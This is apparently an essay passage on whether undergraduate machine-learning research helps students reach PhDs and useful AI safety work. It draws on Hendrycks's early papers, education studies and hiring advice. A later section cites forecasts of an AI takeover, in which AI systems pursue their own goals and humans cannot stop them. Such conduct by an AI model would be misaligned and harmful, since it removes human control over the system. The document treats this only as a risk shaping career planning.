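Some work from this period did not hold up. The detection paper cites two other 2016 preprints by the same pair, including one on detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. Hendrycks later listed one of their papers from this line of work among defences that "often quickly succumb to new attacks".

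### ImageNet-C came after graduation

That remark comes from the final ImageNet-C paper, which he wrote with Thomas Dietterich, a long-established ML researcher at Oregon State University. The first public version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, appeared in July 2018 and lists Hendrycks at Berkeley. He may have begun the work as an undergraduate, but no admissions committee could have read the paper when he applied.

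ImageNet-C contains damaged copies of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to compare image classifiers. There are 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Researchers are meant to test a classifier on these images without training it on them, to measure how well it classifies images with types of damage that were not in its training data.

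Some kinds of damage are much harder to cope with than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scaled the errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each type of corruption, c, they added up the classifier's error rates over the five severities, s, and divided by AlexNet's total:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

If a classifier gets 60% of foggy pictures wrong on average and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the classifier's score for fog is 75%. Its overall score is the average over all 15 types, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

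The final version of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave ResNet-50, a much newer network than AlexNet, an overall score of 76.7%. Much of this improvement over AlexNet reflects fewer errors on clean pictures (23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet). The drop in performance between clean and damaged pictures barely shrank from AlexNet to the ResNets. Classifiers had become more accurate but not much more robust, which matters for anyone who wants to rely on them outside a laboratory.

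*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for leaving out partly hidden, shifted and rotated objects, and proposes a broader test. Hendrycks and Dietterich did include small shifts and rotations in a companion benchmark, but they used it to measure whether a classifier's answer stayed the same, not how often it was right.

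### The two years before the papers

Hendrycks said in the podcast interview that he found GELU in the first week of his first internship, which makes it sound like luck. The unsigned 10,000-hour plan, which he almost certainly wrote, gives a fuller picture. Its author took a natural language processing (NLP) course as an undergraduate, wrote several papers with the teacher the following summer, and worked with Tom Dietterich a year later. This closely matches Hendrycks's own history, since Gimpel works on NLP and his papers with Hendrycks began to appear in June 2016.

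The plan gives years of study, not dates. The calendar below assumes that he took four years and graduated in 2018.

| Period | What the plan describes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Teaching himself ML from online courses and problem sets | |
| Autumn 2015 | A graduate ML course | |
| Winter 2016 | A graduate NLP course with a research project | |
| Spring 2016 | About 40 hours a week of research on his own | |
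| Summer 2016 | Research under the NLP teacher | GELU preprint, June |
| Third year, 2016–17 | Research stalls; ML project courses | Detection paper posted in October, then published at ICLR |
| Summer 2017 | Research with Dietterich, for a second strong letter | |
| December 2017 | PhD applications due | |
| July 2018 | | ImageNet-C preprint |

On this account, he had studied ML for about a year and practised research nearly full-time for a spring before that first week with a supervisor. He also studied the graduate ML course material the summer before taking the course, to get a good grade and have time left over. Through the NLP course, he got a research project and an introduction to someone who could supervise the next one. Other students could do much of this, at least at universities that let undergraduates take graduate courses.

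Hendrycks's third year went badly. He was very poor, lived largely on a meal-replacement drink, was constantly lightheaded, and did not fully recover until graduate school. This hardly showed on his CV, because the detection paper, mostly done the summer before, came out that autumn and appeared at the conference in the spring. He warns that he could not get away with the same lapse now, because admissions have become more competitive.

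### Arguing from one success

Hendrycks's record shows that an undergraduate can go from a graduate course to a first-author conference paper in under a year, without a prestigious fellowship or an original theory. A student who kept to the same timetable would submit a paper in the autumn of the third year and have time to try again if reviewers rejected it.

Nobody can work out a student's chance of success from Hendrycks's record. If a hundred students followed the same timetable and five published at a major conference, those five would give interviews and write advice, and the other ninety-five would mostly go unheard. Scientific American's *Why Are Scientists So Fascinated by Rejection?* describes the same problem with rejected papers, which people tend to hear about only when the author later becomes successful enough to make the rejection look like a mistake. GELU's rejection is a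 good example. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) catalogues 400 activation functions, and very few of their inventors became well known for them.

The field was also less crowded in 2016. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that researchers were then still changing the basic building blocks of neural networks, and he thinks most of the easy improvements to them have since been made. A student who spent next summer looking for a better activation function would probably waste it. Newer areas may offer equally simple experiments, but a beginner needs a supervisor who knows where to find them, and far more students are now competing to do so.

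Hendrycks had some advantages that are hard to copy. He studied next door to an institute full of ML researchers, and one of them had time for him. He was also willing to do 40 hours of research a week alongside his courses, which many students couldn't manage with a job or wouldn't enjoy. The recommendation letters are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the conference paper or two supervisors' accounts of his work did more to get him into Berkeley.

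His case can't independently confirm the 10,000-hour plan either. If he wrote it, the plan is largely his own history turned into instructions, including the two summers with different supervisors and the hard courses put off until the fourth year, so it would match what he did before he succeeded whether or not it works for others. The plan may still be good, but testing it would require studying students who followed it and were chosen before anyone knew how they would do.

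## Does the advice work? Evidence and objections

Education researchers have followed large groups of students from before their outcomes were known, which provides evidence that a single career can't. None of these studies is about machine learning alone, and most record students' plans rather than where they enrolled. They mainly provide evidence on whether research experience helps students enter a PhD. There is much less evidence on whether it helps them do useful safety work later.

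### Do students who do research enter PhDs more often?

Undergraduates who do research are more likely to go on to a PhD, but the research may not be the reason. Labs attract students who already want a research career, and professors choose the most promising of them. Selection effects like this can be very large.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 200 are set on research, and 40% of them will enter a PhD whatever they do at college. The same is true of 5% of the other 800. Labs take 150 students from the first group and 50 from the second.

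| | Set on research | Everyone else | PhD entrants | Rate of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 students in labs | 150, of whom 60 enter | 50, of whom 2.5 enter | 62.5 | 31% |
| 800 students outside labs | 50, of whom 20 enter | 750, of whom 37.5 enter | 57.5 | 7% |

Lab students enter PhDs at more than four times the rate of the others, although the labs changed nobody's prospects.

Researchers usually deal with this by comparing lab students with similar students outside labs. If they could compare students who were equally committed to research, the gap would vanish, but in practice they have to rely on something like a first-year survey. Suppose 150 of the 200 committed students and 200 of the other 800 say in the survey that they plan to do a PhD. Suppose also that equally committed students are equally likely to get into a lab, whatever they answer. Comparing only students who gave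 the same answer then shrinks the gap from 24 percentage points to about 20, even though the true effect is zero.

In *Making a Difference in Science Education*, Eagan, Hurtado and colleagues (2013) surveyed 4,152 students who started college in 2004 hoping to major in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and surveyed them again in 2008. They used each student's background and ambitions on arrival to estimate how likely that student was to join an undergraduate research programme, then weighted the comparison to make participants and non-participants alike in those respects. Participants were 14.5 percentage points more likely than non-participants to plan on a STEM graduate or professional degree.

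The estimate fell to 9 points after further adjustment for what happened during college, such as grades, mentoring by professors and time spent with teaching assistants. It is hard to know which figure to prefer. The lower one leaves out part of the benefit if students found mentors through research, but the higher one overstates the benefit if they got their research places through professors they already knew.

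Both figures describe plans, and the 2008 survey asked about plans and research at the same time, so some students may have decided on graduate school first and then looked for research to improve their applications, as Eagan and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite national data showing that only about half of graduates who planned on further study had enrolled within ten years. Later enrolment figures are more reassuring. Seven years after starting college, STEM graduates who had done research were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to have entered a STEM graduate or professional programme than otherwise similar graduates. However, only about 6% of that group had studied computer science, and the figures also count master's and medical programmes.

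There is some evidence from computing. In *REU Participation Encourages Students to Pursue Graduate Degrees*, Tamer compared students' plans in 2018 with their plans a year later. Among students who wanted a doctorate in 2018, 82% of those who then did an REU still wanted a doctorate, compared with 60% of those who had never done an REU. Among those aiming for a master's, 16% of the REU students changed their goal to a doctorate, compared with 2% of the others.

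Tamer compared students who began with the same plans, which removes the most obvious selection effect. But among students who report the same plans, those who apply for a summer of research are probably more set on a doctorate than those who take an ordinary job. Only 141 students did an REU between the two surveys, so the percentages for each starting plan come from even smaller groups.

An earlier analysis is less encouraging about ordinary lab work. CRA (2016) studied 201 graduating computing students from racial and ethnic minorities. Those who had been through an REU programme that CRA helped to run were more likely to have applied to graduate school in computing than students with no research experience, after allowing for grades and parents' education. Students with other research experience, including at their own university, were not significantly more likely to apply. The sample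 was small, so CRA could easily have missed a real benefit, and the analysis measured applications rather than admissions.

Allocating places by lottery would remove the selection effect. Brutger (2023), in *The PhD Pipeline Initiative Works*, ran a lottery in political science for a one-semester course that prepared first-generation and underrepresented students to apply for PhDs. The course increased the share of students who felt prepared to apply by 48.9 percentage points, and greatly improved their application materials. It was not a research placement, so this doesn't show that research helps. But it suggests that some of what REU students gain could be information about applying, which a reading group could provide far more cheaply. Nobody seems to have run a similar lottery for ML labs, although any REU Site with more good applicants than places could do so.

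The best reason to think that research helps with admission is the selection process, which I find more convincing than any of the survey results. Committees want letters about an applicant's research, and no professor can write a useful one about a student who has done none. But this shows a benefit to the individual applicant, not to applicants as a whole. The number of PhD places depends on funding, so if every applicant had a paper, committees would have to choose among people with papers.

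### Does it lead to useful safety work?

Most studies of what undergraduates learn from research rely on the students' own reports. In *The Relationship between Undergraduate Research Participation and Subsequent Research Performance*, Gilmore, Vieyra and colleagues (2015) instead asked 58 new graduate students at three American universities to write a research proposal within three weeks of starting and revise it at the end of the year. Two trained raters scored the proposals on skills such as forming a testable hypothesis and using earlier work. Students with undergraduate research experience scored higher on every skill, and their scores were more strongly related to how long they had done research than to how independently they had worked or how many people they had worked with.

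This favours continuing in research for longer than one summer, although the students who stayed longest may have been the keenest to begin with. Everyone in the sample had already got into graduate school, and those who got in without research experience presumably had other strengths, which would make the benefit of research look smaller than it is. Only five of the 58 students were in technology subjects such as computer science, and writing a good proposal is only one part of doing research.

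No comparable study seems to have followed ML undergraduates into safety work, so the second claim has to be judged on the arguments alone.

#### Capabilities and drift

Ordinary ML research tends to make AI systems more capable, and a student who thinks those systems are dangerous may not want to help. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). But those companies have enormous resources, and an undergraduate who makes an image classifier half a point more accurate adds almost nothing to their work. GELU is one exception, but nobody could have identified it as one in 2016.

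A student who can choose between projects can lower this risk without giving up much by working on robustness or methods for testing models. Many beginners don't have that choice, and Rogers-Smith, in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, tells them not to worry about whether the project helps with alignment and to work on something that interests the supervisor, because they will get more feedback.

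He worries more that people who mean to spend a couple of years building skills may never move to the most valuable safety work, because they can easily persuade themselves that their current work helps. He thinks this happens even at labs that claim to focus on safety. His warning was about jobs, but a PhD carries the same risk. By the third year, a student who came to work on faster image generation has a grant, an adviser and several half-written papers on the subject, all of which make it harder to change topics.

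Rogers-Smith suggests checking before accepting an offer whether the university has other topics to move to, since PhD students quite often want to switch. Regular contact with people in safety should also help, which is one of the better reasons to stay in a reading group after starting research. Some people who appear to drift will have changed their minds for good reasons, after learning more about how the systems work.

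#### Chasing papers

The research that is quickest to publish is seldom the most valuable. A student with eighteen months until the application deadline has a strong incentive to make a small change to a known method, test it on a standard dataset, and avoid any question that might have no answer. In safety, this can do harm beyond wasting the student's time. If researchers test a defence only against weak attacks and publish it as a success, other people may rely on it.

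Recommendation letters offer some protection, because a supervisor can explain that a modest paper took real insight, or that an impressive one mostly took computing time. Small projects can also be good. The detection paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel was very simple, and they were open about where the method failed. The pressure also eases once a student has shown they can finish a project. I think a third-year student who already has a conference paper would usually do better to spend the remaining time on a harder safety problem than on a second paper of the same kind, even if the work leads to nothing they can list on a CV.

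#### Who can afford to do research

Many students need their evenings and summers to earn money, and many attend universities with no ML group. Eagan and colleagues found that students at more selective colleges were more likely to plan on STEM graduate study. The probability rose by 4.3 percentage points for every 100 points on the average SAT score (a standardised admissions test) of a college's new students, even after the researchers accounted for many differences between students.

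The association between research and graduate plans, however, was about the same across colleges and did not differ significantly by race or gender. If that holds for ML, students at little-known colleges gain as much ambition from research as anyone else, and the unfairness lies in who gets a place and how much weight a committee gives an unfamiliar professor's letter. But ambition may not be enough, since Black and Latino students in the study were more likely than comparable white students to plan on STEM graduate degrees, yet nationally these groups entered graduate programmes at lower rates.

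Paid REU places and fellowships such as MATS help some of these students. Others can do research after graduating, in a research-focused master's or as a research assistant. Rogers-Smith points out that grants may be available when a university can't pay. Students can also do a safety fellowship before applying for a PhD. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a guide for people hoping to start in autumn 2025, recommends that recent graduates of programmes such as MATS apply even if they are unsure about a PhD. Its author applied after a safety research programme and about a year of technical work, and received several good offers.

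These later routes cost money, and the students who most need a second chance at research are often the least able to pay for one. A master's degree may mean tuition fees, and a research assistant gives up an engineer's salary, which Rogers-Smith put at upwards of $100,000 in 2022. Applying to ten programmes, at around $80 each, costs about $800.

### If there isn't much time

A student who starts college in 2026 would finish a PhD in 2035 or 2036, but some prominent researchers expect the danger to come much sooner. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant a world in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions humans make now, and in which a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.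 He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer for whom the lectures are named, also gave a bleak warning, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

Three years from November 2026 is November 2029, a month before this student would submit PhD applications. On Christiano's view, then, much of the danger would come while the student was still an undergraduate.

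Even a high risk of takeover leaves some chance that the student's work will come in time. Suppose, as a simplification rather than Christiano's own forecast, that the chance of a takeover were 10% every year. The student would have a 73% chance of reaching the end of 2029 without one, and a 39% chance of reaching the end of 2035. A plan that leads to useful work by 2029 would then usually be in time, while one that produces it only after the PhD would be too late more often than not. Rogers-Smith considers timing much less of a problem if artificial general intelligence is fifteen years away.

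Students who arrive with research experience can do useful work well before the degree ends. Rogers-Smith's view that a PhD student would probably do no useful work within five years is too pessimistic, at least for them. Other researchers built on Hendrycks's detection paper within a year, while he was still an undergraduate. Research experience also appeals to employers hiring ML engineers, while engineering experience helps less with a PhD application. Rogers-Smith therefore suggests that people who can't decide focus on research for now, and perhaps apply for both PhDs and engineering jobs.

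*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that starting a PhD doesn't commit a student to six years, and that someone with an offer can wait until September to decide whether to start. The guide cautions that dropping out may upset the adviser and harm the safety community. Professors who have lost one safety-minded student halfway through a project may well hesitate to take another. Students who doubt they will finish therefore have good reason to tell the adviser before accepting.

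Forecasts of short timelines matter most to people who could already do something else. A fourth-year student with a PhD offer and a job offer from a good safety team should probably take the job if they find Christiano convincing. A first-year student who has never trained a model doesn't have that option. They could work on policy or campaigning, and someone who expects a takeover by 2029 might reasonably do that. But if they want to do technical work, they have to learn how to do research, and a lab is still a good place for that.

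### When AI does the beginner's work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of the work that labs once gave beginners to learn on. A PhD student who once welcomed an undergraduate's help may now find that explaining a task to one takes longer than giving it to an agent. Labs have other reasons to take undergraduates, since professors are teachers, REU grants pay for training, and every group needs future PhD students. It is unclear how many places labs will keep for those reasons alone.

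Agents help students as well, especially those without a lab. In 2022 DeepMind said it would probably interview candidates for engineering jobs if they shared its interests and could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. A student with an agent may now need far less time, and can try more ideas. But reproducing a paper also gives an employer weaker evidence of the student's ability than it did in 2022.

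Being first author on a published paper is also weaker evidence that a student can do research if an agent wrote the code and drafted the text. The personal statement has probably lost some of its value too, since *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* was already advising applicants to have a language model point out its flaws. Committees will have to rely more on supervisors who saw the student choose an experiment or explain why one had failed. This makes a lab more attractive than working alone, provided the professor sees the student's work.

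Conferences have different rules on the use of AI in papers and revise them often, so a student should check the current rules before submitting and tell co-authors what the agent did.

Heavy use of agents could also leave students with papers but without the skills those papers are supposed to show. Gilmore and colleagues drew on research suggesting that people acquire new skills through deliberate practice over time, and a student who hands every failed run to an agent gets very little practice. On a first project, it is probably worth designing the experiments and working out what went wrong unaided before asking an agent to check the work, even if the paper misses a deadline.
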